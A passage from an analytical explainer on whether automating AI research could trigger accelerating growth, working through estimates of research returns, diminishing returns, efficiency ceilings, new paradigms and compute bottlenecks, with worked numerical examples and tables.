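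Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, so a single jump in effort is unlikely to explain it. Either AI's contribution must have kept growing or other causes helped. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

A company can keep AI's contribution growing for a while by moving chips from other uses to AI researchers. With r at 0.8, software can grow twice as fast for as long as research effort also grows twice as fast. But the share of computing power used this way grew 100-fold in six months at OpenAI, and that cannot happen many times before the share reaches 100%.

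A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace of AI progress over the long run. With a loop strength of 0.5, successive rounds of feedback turn a 1% improvement in AI into a 2% improvement. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, AI then improves twice as fast as it would without the loop. In general, a loop of strength m, where m is below 1, multiplies the long-run rate of progress by 1/(1−m).

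By this formula, METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 times implies a loop strength of 0.47, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a range of 0.33 to 0.64. These values assume that the loop caused the whole speed-up and has already had its full effect. Cunningham and colleagues' strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's result is therefore consistent with a loop that is well short of sustaining itself and depends on continued growth in staff and chips.

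The result is also consistent with a feedback loop that has already passed the threshold, because acceleration can be modest at first. METR's figure is a single average over about a year, so it cannot show whether the growth rate has levelled off or is still rising.

### Measurements that would settle it

Economists would need to compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of all research effort, including AI labour and experiments, to estimate r itself. Faster software growth alone is not enough to estimate r. If software efficiency used to triple each year and now rises ninefold, its growth rate has doubled. If research effort has also gone from tripling to rising ninefold, r is still 1. If effort now rises 27-fold a year, r is only about 0.67. This calculation is exact only when growth is steady, so during an acceleration economists would have to fit the full equation to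 the data.

An r above 1 would not produce self-sustaining acceleration if extra AI labour raised total research effort only slightly. To test for it, researchers would also have to measure how much a better model adds to research when the number of staff and chips stays the same. Repeating this measurement for each new model would show whether the strength of the feedback loop is approaching 1.

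Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour could reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help show how much the need to run experiments limits what extra AI researchers can do, although they would be subject to the same errors as other staff surveys.

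Companies could also publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. There are no public data on how much they spend running AI for research. METR had access to Anthropic's records of headcount, training compute, software efficiency and spending on AI agents. Anthropic therefore already has much of the data needed to estimate r, but outsiders cannot yet do so.

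## Whether returns measured on human researchers apply to AI

Outsiders lack the data to measure r directly for automated research, so forecasters usually estimate β and λ from human research and apply them to machines. But those estimates reflect both obstacles that would slow any researcher, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, and limits of human lives and brains that an AI researcher might escape.

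Something that slows research raises β only if it slows research more as technology advances. A researcher who spends half her time on paperwork makes half as much progress at every level of technology, which lowers the constant c but does not change β. If paperwork takes up more of her time as the field advances, β is higher. Similarly, an AI that works ten times as fast as a person at every level of technology raises c but does not lower β.

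### Easy discoveries

Kortum's model, which treats each attempt at an invention as a random draw, shows why a shortage of easy discoveries would affect AI too. If an invention that is twice as good is 8.6 times as rare, researchers need 8.6 times as many draws to beat the best existing invention after every doubling of technology, which corresponds to a β of 3.1. An AI that draws a million times as fast as a person will reach the difficult inventions sooner, but its β is still 3.1.

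To lower β, AI would have to choose its attempts better than people do, and its advantage would have to grow as technology advanced.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones studied the records of American inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He found that inventors were making their first invention at a later age, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, as we would expect if the amount they had to learn before inventing something new was growing.

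AI could avoid much of this burden. Universities have to teach every new researcher from the beginning, but a developer can train a model once and copy it. A larger stock of knowledge may make the training run more expensive, but the developer spreads that cost over all the copies.

Longer education probably explains only a small part of the fall in human research productivity. A researcher who starts work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of her career. Even losing half of it would only halve her lifetime output, whereas research productivity in the American economy fell 41-fold.

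Specialisation may matter more, because members of a team have to explain to one another what a single person might once have known. Trammell and Korinek point out that each extra human researcher is a separate brain that communicates only slowly with others, whereas extra spending on AI can pay for a larger, well-integrated system. Returns to extra research effort might then diminish more slowly, or even increase, which would mean a higher λ. Trammell and Korinek compare estimates based on human researchers to a study of population growth that assumes everyone must live on a separate farm and nobody can gather in laboratories or cities.

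Ageing may also limit human researchers. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that older scientists get better at linking previously unconnected work but keep returning to familiar references, while younger scientists are more likely to replace established ideas. Developers can retire an old model, but a new one trained on the same literature may also favour familiar ideas.

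### The falling average ability of researchers

When a profession expands quickly, it may have to recruit less able people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much this has happened in American research. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

Bloom and colleagues could not have detected such a decline, because they measured research effort by dividing research spending by average graduate pay. Suppose that 100 researchers each earn $50,000, and that later there are 200 researchers who are half as able and earn $25,000 each. Total spending is still $5 million and buys the same total ability. But dividing it by the new average pay gives 200 researchers, so research effort seems to have doubled.

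Ekerdt and Wu could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in their talent for research and for other graduate jobs. They choose their education and work by comparing pay and other benefits. The economists then looked for the distribution of talent that best matched two patterns in the data:

- People who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while people who left other graduate jobs for research had earned about 20% more than those who stayed. In the model, this means that people on the borderline between the two kinds of work are less able than the average researcher.
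- Earnings among graduates became more unequal as graduates rose from about 10% of the labour force to 37%. The model attributes this to colleges admitting people with a wider range of ability.

The estimated average ability of researchers fell by 49%. Nearly all of the decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which slightly offset the decline. The number of researchers rose sixfold, so effective research effort rose only about threefold.

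Correcting for the fall in researchers' average ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In the semi-endogenous model, long-run growth is proportional to 1/β when λ is 1, so the correction lowers β by 46%. Ekerdt and Wu call this part of diminishing returns transitional, because average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. A λ below 1, by contrast, reduces the gain from extra researchers even if they are all equally able.

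The 49% estimate assumes that selection caused all of the increase in inequality among graduates. If pay also spread out for other reasons, average ability fell by less than the estimate implies. Ekerdt and Wu note that it fell by more if other forces narrowed the distribution of pay. As a check, they calculated how much higher graduates' pay advantage would have been if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Their answer of 32% is close to an earlier estimate of about 30%.

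In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not depend on pay. American inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Test scores of people who became scientists and engineers also fell between two generations, while those of other workers did not. They caution that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the patent result, since newer inventors might gain less from each year of experience. The two causes therefore overlap, so subtracting a separate estimate for each from β could count the same effect twice.

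The abstract of a newer version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which uses data up to 2021, again reports that average ability halved. It concludes that research productivity, adjusted for ability, fell half as much as earlier studies found.

### What constant quality would do to r

A developer can copy its best model as often as its chips allow, so the thousandth AI researcher is as good as the first. Trammell and Korinek therefore suggest that the r without selection is the better guide to automated research. They put this r at about 3/5 for the whole economy, instead of 1/3.

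An r of 3/5 corresponds to a β of about 1.7 when λ is 1. Fully automating research would then put the economy almost exactly on the threshold for explosive growth, even if machines still performed only 40% of production tasks. With a β of 3.1, automating research alone could not bring the economy to that threshold.

Ekerdt and Wu's own data suggest an even higher r. Their uncorrected count of researchers since 1960 gives a β of 1.8, or an r of 0.56. Correcting for ability multiplies this by 1.85, which raises r to about 1.03. The choice of period and measure of research effort therefore matters about as much as the correction for ability.

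The effect on AI software could be just as important, but these results can't be used to estimate it because they describe the whole American workforce. Purely as an illustration, suppose economists measure an r of 0.8 for human researchers. With λ equal to 1, β is 1.25. If a quarter of that β reflects falling researcher quality, then β for AI of constant quality is 0.94 and r is about 1.07. With fully automated research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software would then raise the growth rate by about 4%. If β were still 1.25, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 16%.

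In general, r rises above 1 if the share of β that affects only humans is larger than 1 − r. That share must exceed 20% when r is 0.8 and 68% when r is 0.32. Small errors in the share economists attribute to human limits therefore matter most for technologies whose estimated r is close to 1.

### Duplication among copies

Many copies of the best model may also try the same thing if they start with the same knowledge and judge ideas in the same way. The estimate of r already includes duplication among human researchers, so it would change only if AI researchers duplicated more or less work than people do. In the illustration, r falls back below 1 if λ is more than about 6% lower for AI than for people.

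Coordination could prevent this. Suppose there are 100 equally promising projects and each researcher independently chooses one at random. Fifty researchers will cover about 39 different projects on average, and 100 will cover about 63. Doubling the number of researchers raises the number of projects covered by 60%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. If a coordinator gives each researcher a different project, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of projects covered, and λ is 1. If identical copies all choose the project that looks best to them, they cover only one project, however many copies there are.

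AI systems might coordinate better than people because they can exchange results quickly and don't compete for careers or credit. But a company would have to organise them to do so, and competing companies would still have reasons to hide their results from one another.

Evidence from scientists who use AI tools suggests that duplication is a concern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The study does not measure how copies of one model would divide up a problem, and scientists who were already productive may have been more likely to adopt AI.

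### Institutions

Some of the fall in research productivity may come from how people organise research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the standard reading of the data and describes movements to make research institutions more efficient or to increase science funding. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* accepts that people seem to be getting worse at producing useful new ideas but argues that the slowdown is avoidable.

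Whether AI would face the same obstacles depends on the field. A software company can test a new training method on its own chips without applying for a grant or regulatory approval. A drug company has to run trials on patients, which take time even if AI designed the drug. If AI produced proposals faster than human committees could review them, the wait for review would limit the share of research that AI could do, even if β were lower.

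### AI that changes the search

Besides differing from people in quality, numbers or organisation, AI might change how researchers look for new ideas. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. One of his examples is Edison's electric lighting network, which combined the light bulb with the way companies already distributed gas.

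In such a model, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. Researchers don't run out of combinations to try, but most combinations are useless, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl studied how AI could help with this problem by predicting which combinations are likely to succeed, so researchers can rank molecules, materials or designs before they pay for tests. Trammell and Korinek note that ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider large combinations of ideas at once. Large AI models that keep growing could consider more, so they might have a lower β.

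This argument depends on AI models continuing to improve. If AI always removed 99% of bad candidates, research would take much less effort, but β would not change as long as good candidates kept getting rarer at the old rate. β falls only if AI's predictions improve enough to offset part of the increase in difficulty.

AI's predictions may instead get worse in new areas, because there is less data to learn from. Bazzichi and colleagues review several studies with mixed results. AI helped drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in companies with enough expertise to reject false leads. But after the release of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, basic research increased most on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

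Trammell and Korinek raise the related possibility that researchers need information that comes only from making and using products. If so, even research by a large number of "virtual Einsteins" would eventually depend on output growth, and faster computers alone would not remove that limit.

### When firms choose closer ideas

Bazzichi and colleagues consider firms that can choose how different the ideas they combine are. A combination of distant ideas is less likely to succeed, but it adds more to knowledge when it does. A successful firm has a monopoly until another firm makes the next innovation.

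AI makes distant combinations easier, which encourages ambitious research. It also makes all firms faster and research cheaper, so more firms enter and each innovator loses its monopoly sooner. The model assumes that distant combinations create more opportunities for later researchers. An ambitious firm therefore helps the competitors that will replace it, which matters more when AI lets them act quickly.

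In the model's main simulation, firms choose more distant ideas as AI's share of research tasks rises to about 80%, then begin to choose closer ones. Knowledge growth keeps rising past that point because more frequent innovations make up for their smaller size.

Growth slows only in an alternative simulation, where distant ideas bring larger gains and more follow-up opportunities, and firms interfere with one another less. In that simulation, firms begin to choose closer ideas when AI performs about 25% of tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising until AI performs about 70%, after which further automation reduces it. If distant ideas do not create extra opportunities for competitors, the reversal disappears and more automation always leads firms to choose more distant combinations.

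This result concerns incentives and does not change the estimate of β. In the model, each innovation raises knowledge by the same percentage no matter how advanced technology is, so a constant number of research firms can sustain exponential growth. The slowdown also depends on competition between firms. Bazzichi and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, firms choose ideas that are closer together than is best for society. They suggest that longer protection for innovators may encourage more radical research.

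Joshua Gans reaches a different result in models that they also review. Moderately capable AI makes research in familiar areas easier, so scientists stay there, and only highly capable AI leads them to explore new areas. But this more original research can spread knowledge more thinly and slow growth, even though AI makes each scientist more productive.

### Research that relies more on capital

In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson (2024) estimated the idea production function for deep learning using two computer-vision tasks. They found that progress depended considerably more on capital than in traditional research. They argue that wider use of deep learning could speed up growth, because greater investment in research equipment makes scientists and engineers more productive.

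In the model of technology and capital, κ is higher when capital plays a larger role in research. More output then funds more research even before AI has replaced all the researchers. But adding AI researchers without adding chips then achieves less, as in the earlier calculation that counted experiments as research effort. Reliance on capital can therefore strengthen growth that depends on new investment while weakening a rapid acceleration on existing chips.

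Trammell and Korinek also point to the mild diminishing returns in chips and software as a reason r might be higher for AI. They add that the estimate of r = 5 for chips assumes the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. If better materials, optics or software from other industries helped chip designers, part of the progress came from research that the estimate left out, so r for chip research alone is lower than 5.

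## Whether returns stay the same as technology advances

Research problems would get harder even for an AI without human limits, and the rate at which they get harder may change. Economists have measured r only over a limited range. American TFP has doubled about one and a half times since the 1930s, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. In the software example with r = 1.2, software goes through 15 doublings in four years and another 15 in the next six months. Such a forecast assumes that r stays the same through all 30 doublings.

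### The case for a fixed r

When r is fixed, technology follows a power law, so each doubling of total research multiplies technology by the same factor. Long records are at least consistent with a fixed r. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why American productivity growth had not risen although research employment had increased sharply over forty years. A power law fits that pattern. Chips kept improving at a steady rate for more than four decades while the industry's research effort rose 18-fold. The average r for chips over that time, about 5, rules out a collapse in r, but not a gradual decline.

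A fixed r is also a simpler assumption. Economists can barely estimate one exponent from the available data, as the range of 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision shows. If they also tried to estimate how fast r changes, their estimates would be even less certain. They have no evidence for any particular rate of decline, so a forecaster who assumes one is guessing, and that guess can determine the forecast.

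The assumption that returns stay the same doesn't have to hold forever. Ord points out that exponential growth is often a good model of the start of a process that later levels off, and that hyperbolic growth could be useful in the same way. If the ceiling on technology is many orders of magnitude above today's level, the equation might be accurate only briefly and still cover a very large improvement.

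### What a fixed r assumes about undiscovered ideas

In Kortum's random-search model, r stays constant only under certain conditions. Each research attempt is a draw from a fixed pool of possible techniques, and firms use only the best one found so far.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares finding a better technique to setting a temperature record. If the climate isn't changing and someone has recorded the temperature for N days, the chance that the next day sets a new record is about 1 in N. Likewise, after researchers have drawn N techniques from a probability distribution, only about one further draw in N would beat the best so far. Progress therefore depends on how quickly better techniques become rarer, that is, on the shape of the distribution's upper tail.

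If the quality of techniques has a Pareto tail, r is constant, because each doubling of quality makes techniques rarer by the same factor however advanced technology already is. For a β of 3.1, that factor is 8.6.

In an exponential distribution, each additional unit of quality makes techniques rarer by the same factor. If one draw in a thousand reaches a quality of 10, then one in a million reaches 20 and one in a trillion reaches 40. Researchers therefore need a thousand times as many draws to reach 20 as to reach 10, and a million times as many to reach 40 as to reach 20.

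The best technique is now proportional to ln N, the natural logarithm of the number of draws. A 1% increase in N adds about 0.01 to ln N, which is an increase of 1/ln N percent. Therefore

r = 1/ln N

After a million draws r is 0.072, and after a trillion it is 0.036, exactly half as much.

Some distributions have an upper limit. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 100 draws is on average 99% of the way to the limit, so all later research can add only about 1%, and r falls to zero.

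| Distribution of techniques | Best technique after N draws | r after a million draws | r after a trillion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with β = 3.1 | proportional to N^0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Lognormal (the logarithm of quality follows a standard bell curve) | about e^√(2 ln N) | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | proportional to ln N | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Uniform, with an upper limit | about 1 − 1/N | 0.000001 | practically 0 |

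An exponential distribution cannot explain an r of 5 for chips, because 1/ln N is that high only at the first draw. But the more flexible Weibull distribution allows r to start at any level, and r still halves between a million draws and a trillion.

Such a slow decline would be hard to see in past data. If total research rose 23-fold after the first million draws, r would fall by less than a fifth, which fluctuations in measured TFP growth could easily hide.

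Falling returns could still stop an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research on software with a fixed number of chips, λ is 1, and techniques follow a Weibull distribution in which r is 1.2 after a million draws. By the time total research has risen 16-fold and software is about 20 times better, r has dropped to 1. The growth rate peaks before then, at 11% above its starting level. If r had stayed at 1.2, the growth rate would have risen without limit.

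### How combinations of ideas could keep r constant

Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto tail to explain steady growth, and he asked whether more ordinary distributions could produce it. With an exponential tail, steady growth in the number of draws raises technology by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

His solution starts from the observation, also central to Weitzman's work, that new ideas combine old ones. He compares ideas to recipes. If a cook can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion. Each recipe is a draw from the distribution. If the distribution has an exponential tail, doubling the number of ingredients makes the best recipe twice as good, and so doubles the level of technology.

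If each new ingredient takes researchers the same amount of work, doubling total research doubles technology, so r is 1 at every level of technology. In Jones's full model, the work per ingredient can rise or fall as the number of ingredients grows, but r is still constant. A growing population of researchers produces steady exponential growth even without a Pareto tail.

The normal, logistic and gamma distributions give the same result, although the growth rate depends on the distribution. But with a lognormal tail, which is thicker, growth accelerates, and with the much thinner Gompertz tail, technology rises only by a constant amount each year. So r stays constant only if the number of draws increases at a pace that suits the shape of the tail. The lognormal case also shows that r could rise as technology advances.

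The model depends on the generous assumption that researchers can find the best new recipe with roughly the same effort each time they add an ingredient, even though adding one to the first forty creates another trillion recipes. If they had to test each recipe separately, r would again be 1/ln N.

Jones offers several defences. Researchers may be able to reject bad combinations at a glance. The economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to an early seminar on combinatorial ideas by asking whether most of them weren't like "chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters similarly find good moves quickly among an enormous number of possibilities. Research teams have also been getting larger, perhaps because more complex combinations take more people to evaluate.

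Patents provide some evidence on the shape of the tail. With a Pareto tail, each record-breaking idea is on average the same percentage improvement on the previous one, so a constant flow of new ideas can sustain steady growth. With a thin tail, new ideas are smaller percentage improvements, so steady growth requires more of them every year. Kortum observed that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with a Pareto tail.

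More recent data fit the thin tail better. The American patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to inventors in the United States. Changes in patent law explain part of the rise in patents, but patenting was already growing in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990. Jones also uses data from Kelly and colleagues, who identified breakthrough patents by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. The yearly number of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, though it fell during the Second World War and was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980.

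Jones concludes that the evidence favours his model over Kortum's. But his constant r depends on how much effort it takes to evaluate combinations, and patent counts are weak evidence of that. If he is right about the thin tail but wrong about the evaluation effort, the same data suggest that r has been falling.

### Ceilings on efficiency

Jones's result also requires a distribution with no upper limit. Efficiency probably has one, because every task requires some minimum amount of computing, and a chip can do only so much computing with a given amount of energy. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, the default ceiling for hardware is fewer than 17 doublings away.

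In the standard growth model, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, because the hundredth doubling of the technology level multiplies the required research effort by the same factor as the first. Ord calls this a by-product of the "simple power-law model" and notes that a slightly more flexible equation can easily produce a plateau.

The logistic curve is the best-known case:

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/M)

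Here M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When technology reaches 1% of the ceiling, fewer than seven doublings remain, but growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, a difference that would be almost undetectable. At half the ceiling, with one doubling left, the growth rate is half of k. Estimates made far below a ceiling therefore provide very little information about where it is.

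A particular technology may also level off long before it reaches the limits of physics. Ord mentions that even a perfect silicon chip may be far less efficient than some other kind of computer, and that even an ideal neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack the information AI needs for some skills, or AI systems may become too complex to improve further.

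Whether technology has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the average time between its mistakes can grow without limit. Progress that follows a power law on one of these measures would therefore not follow a power law on the other, and an r estimated from efficiency may not apply to capability. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods master fields with no clear way of scoring an answer.

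### What a falling return does to a software explosion

In the earlier software example, the growth rate g is proportional to S^(λ−β), where S is the software level. The exponent λ−β is the elasticity of growth to software, or the percentage change in the growth rate when software improves by 1%. It is 0.2 when β is 1 and r is 1.2.

Suppose the elasticity falls linearly to −1 over 12 doublings of software, a roughly 4,000-fold improvement. At −1, each further doubling halves the growth rate, so software improves by only a constant amount each year.

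If the elasticity starts at 0.2, it falls by 0.1 with each doubling and reaches zero after two doublings. It averages 0.1 over that period, so the growth rate peaks at 2^(0.1 × 2), or 1.15 times its initial value. If the elasticity starts at 1, it reaches zero after six doublings and averages 0.5, so the growth rate peaks at 2^(0.5 × 6), or 8 times its initial value.

| Elasticity at the start | Highest growth rate (start = 1) | Software level at that point | Growth rate after 12 doublings | Growth rate after 12 doublings if the elasticity never fell |
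|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 4 | 0.04 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 4,096 |

Both cases lead to a blow-up if the elasticity is fixed, but they look very different if it falls. If software initially triples each year, the stronger case produces more than five years' worth of progress at the initial rate in its fastest twelve months, while the weaker case never produces more than 1.15 years' worth in that time.

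The peak growth rate also depends on how many doublings the elasticity takes to fall to −1. If it took 24 doublings instead of 12, the peaks would be 1.32 and 64 times the initial growth rate. Taking twice as many doublings squares each multiple, so uncertainty about the number of doublings matters much more when the initial feedback is strong.

Growth can keep accelerating as r falls, provided r never drops below 1. Ord describes a case where each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues, with each one's output proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The growth rate doubles as that number rises from 100 to 10,000, but doubles again only when it reaches 100 million. The elasticity shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so growth speeds up forever without the equation ever giving an infinite value.

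### A forecast that includes a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast what happens once AI has automated AI research, using a model in which returns (r) decline as software approaches its effective limits. The main inputs are how much automation initially speeds up software progress, the initial value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches those limits. They ran the model many times with different inputs and put the probability of more than three years of AI progress arriving within one year at about 60%.

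This probability is higher than the roughly even odds that Forethought and Tadepalli give for sustained acceleration. One reason could be the initial speed-up, which can produce a very fast year even if r is close to 1. Suppose automation immediately triples the pace of software progress, and the elasticity then falls from 0.2 as in the weaker case above. The first year would bring about 3.2 years' worth of progress at the old pace, although growth would never rise more than 15% above its new starting rate.

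The distance to the limits is the least certain input. To estimate it, one author asked various people how AI software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the answers. In a comment on the work, the same author called the estimate especially speculative and accepted as fair the criticism that the range should be much wider, which would make "really dramatic intelligence explosions" more likely.

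A wider range could also include much closer limits. These would reduce how far the explosion could go but have little effect on the chance of a fast first year, since three years' progress takes fewer than five doublings of software in the example with the initial tripling.

### Whether new paradigms renew returns

A common reply to the argument that progress hits a ceiling is that researchers switch to a new approach when an old one stops producing gains. Each approach may follow an S-shaped curve, but a series of such curves can look like a power law. Silicon chips, for example, may be far from the physical limits of computing, so computing could keep improving with another technology after silicon reaches its ceiling.

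The reply is plausible, but it supports a constant r only if new paradigms arrive often enough. Suppose each paradigm makes software 64 times better, which is six doublings. If total research has to rise 32-fold (five doublings) to get through each paradigm and find the next, r averages 6/5, or 1.2. If it has to rise 128-fold (seven doublings), r averages 6/7, or about 0.86, and automated research on a fixed number of chips slows down over the long run even though new paradigms keep arriving.

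Historical estimates of r, the returns to research, already include the effects of some new paradigms. The r of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish includes the jump in efficiency from the switch to neural networks. The r of 5 for chips covers more than four decades in which engineers solved one manufacturing problem after another. New paradigms are therefore a reason to expect r to stay at its measured value. They would raise it only if they came more often, or brought larger gains, than in the past.

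A revival can be temporary, as it was in cancer research, where productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply.

A new paradigm also has to arrive in time. According to Ord, designing a better way to train a model takes months, while developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, takes decades. AI might shorten both. But if software went through ten doublings in two years, a new kind of chip factory would probably come too late to affect them. Researchers could try a new approach to software much sooner.

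Returns can also improve after a weak period. If the elasticity were −0.1, software would double ten times before its growth rate halved. A new approach with a higher r could appear during that time and restart the acceleration. An r below 1 today is therefore evidence against an explosion but doesn't rule one out, and an r above 1 doesn't guarantee one.

### A lower return to chip research

In Davidson and colleagues' condition for linked sectors, the return to chip research contributes 5 of the total of 7.53, so a decline in that return would do the most damage. If it fell to 1 and everything else stayed the same, the condition for equal automation in every sector would become

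f × (1 + 1 + 0.53 + 1) > 1

The threshold then rises from 13% of tasks to 1/3.53, or 28%. If AI works only on software and chips, the threshold rises from 17% to 50%. If only chip research is automated, it rises from 20% to 100%, so all chip research would have to be automated to reach it.

Returns to research could also change partway through the acceleration. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, an economy where AI performs 20% of tasks in every sector starts well above the threshold for self-sustaining feedback and reaches the singularity in nine years. But if the return to chip research declined as chips improved, the feedback would stop being self-sustaining once that return fell below about 2.5. At 15% automation, the cutoff would be about 4.1.

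Chips would keep improving after that, and AI would still speed up growth. With a chip return of 1 and 20% automation, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.71, so successive rounds of feedback turn a 1% increase in the AI workforce into a 3.4% increase. This effect is large, but it depends on continued growth from outside the loop.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill had already lowered their chip estimate, partly because they expected returns to decline. Their final figure is somewhat below 4, which is above 2.5 but slightly too low for the economy with 15% automation. Even a moderate adjustment can therefore change the answer for an economy near the threshold.

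### How far ahead a fixed r is reliable

Assuming a fixed r is reasonable when technology will double only a few times, as in forecasts of growth without automation. At 1.3% a year, TFP doubles less than twice in a century, so even a 100-year forecast covers about as much technological progress as the data used to estimate r.

Assuming constant returns is also reasonable for the first year or so of automated software research. If the elasticity stays at 0.2 and software initially triples each year, software is 3.5 times better after one year. If the elasticity instead falls by 0.1 per doubling, software is 3.3 times better, a smaller difference than the errors in measuring r. But after four years, software is about 40,000 times better with the fixed elasticity and about 72 times better with the falling one, which is slightly less than the 81 times from steady tripling.

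A fixed r can therefore help predict whether automated research would begin to accelerate, but it is unreliable for predicting how long the acceleration would last or how far technology would advance, because those depend on r at levels of technology that nobody has observed. Any date on which an equation gives infinite output is unreliable for the same reason, since reaching infinite output takes an unlimited number of doublings.

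Forecasters can reduce the problem by showing results for several possible declines and distances to the ceiling. Ord also suggests watching how the elasticity changes as AI improves, because a single value is of little use for predicting what comes next. If the elasticity fell from 0.4 to 0.2 over two doublings of software, growth would still be speeding up, but another two doublings at the same pace of decline would end the acceleration.

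## Limits that remain when research is automated

Even if r stayed above 1 through many doublings of technology, automated research could slow down for lack of something AI cannot supply, such as patients for a clinical trial or chips for an experiment. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (θ). Most of the earlier conditions for explosive growth set θ to 1, which means that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. When θ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits research output no matter how much of the others is available.

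### The ceiling on research effort

Suppose a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among many equally important tasks. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of each. If θ is below 1, total research effort rises at most by a factor of

(1−f)^(−1/(1−θ))

The formula combines two gains. People move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which each get 1/(1−f) times as much labour. The automated tasks also no longer limit what the rest contribute, which multiplies effort by a further (1−f)^(−θ/(1−θ)). If θ is 0.5, each gain is twofold and the ceiling is 4 when AI does half of the tasks, rising to tenfold and 100 when it does 90%.

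| θ | Ceiling at 50% automation | Ceiling at 90% | Ceiling at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2,200 | 4.6 million |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10^20 |

Tadepalli's limits of about sixfold and 370-fold come from the same formula with θ set to 0.61. Once AI does most of the work, small differences in θ change the limit greatly.

A ceiling of 100 still allows a burst of progress. Suppose r and λ both equal 1 for software research, and efficiency has been tripling every year. If AI raised research effort 100-fold overnight and effort then stayed constant, the first year would bring more than four years of progress at the old rate, and the second less than eight months' worth.

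### Telling bottlenecks apart from harder ideas

In this example, the ceiling stops research effort from growing, and the rising difficulty of ideas then slows progress. A bottleneck limits how much effort AI can add at a given moment, however hard the ideas are. The exponent β determines how the progress from a given amount of effort changes as technology advances. If β were 0, effort at the ceiling of 100 would keep technology growing 100 times as fast indefinitely.

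More of the missing input removes a bottleneck at once, but it does not make the remaining ideas any easier to find.

A shortage of laboratories is easy to confuse in data with ideas getting harder to find, because in both cases the number of researchers grows and progress fails to keep up. Suppose that research depends equally on people and laboratories, θ is 0.5, and ideas are not getting harder to find. If a country hires ten times as many researchers but builds no new laboratories, research effort and the growth rate of technology both rise only 1.8-fold. An economist who counts only researchers will find that research productivity has fallen by more than four-fifths, and may wrongly conclude that β is high. Bloom and colleagues reduce this risk by counting all research spending, including equipment.

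Historical estimates of r can also miss a bottleneck. AI companies have added chips as well as staff, so an estimate above 1 does not show that AI researchers could accelerate progress with a fixed number of chips.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure θ between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

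The method assumes that companies minimize their research costs. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computing power will buy much more computing power per employee. If a 1% fall in the relative price of computing leads to 2% more computing power per employee, θ is 2. If the company keeps the same amount of computing power per employee whatever the price, θ is 0.

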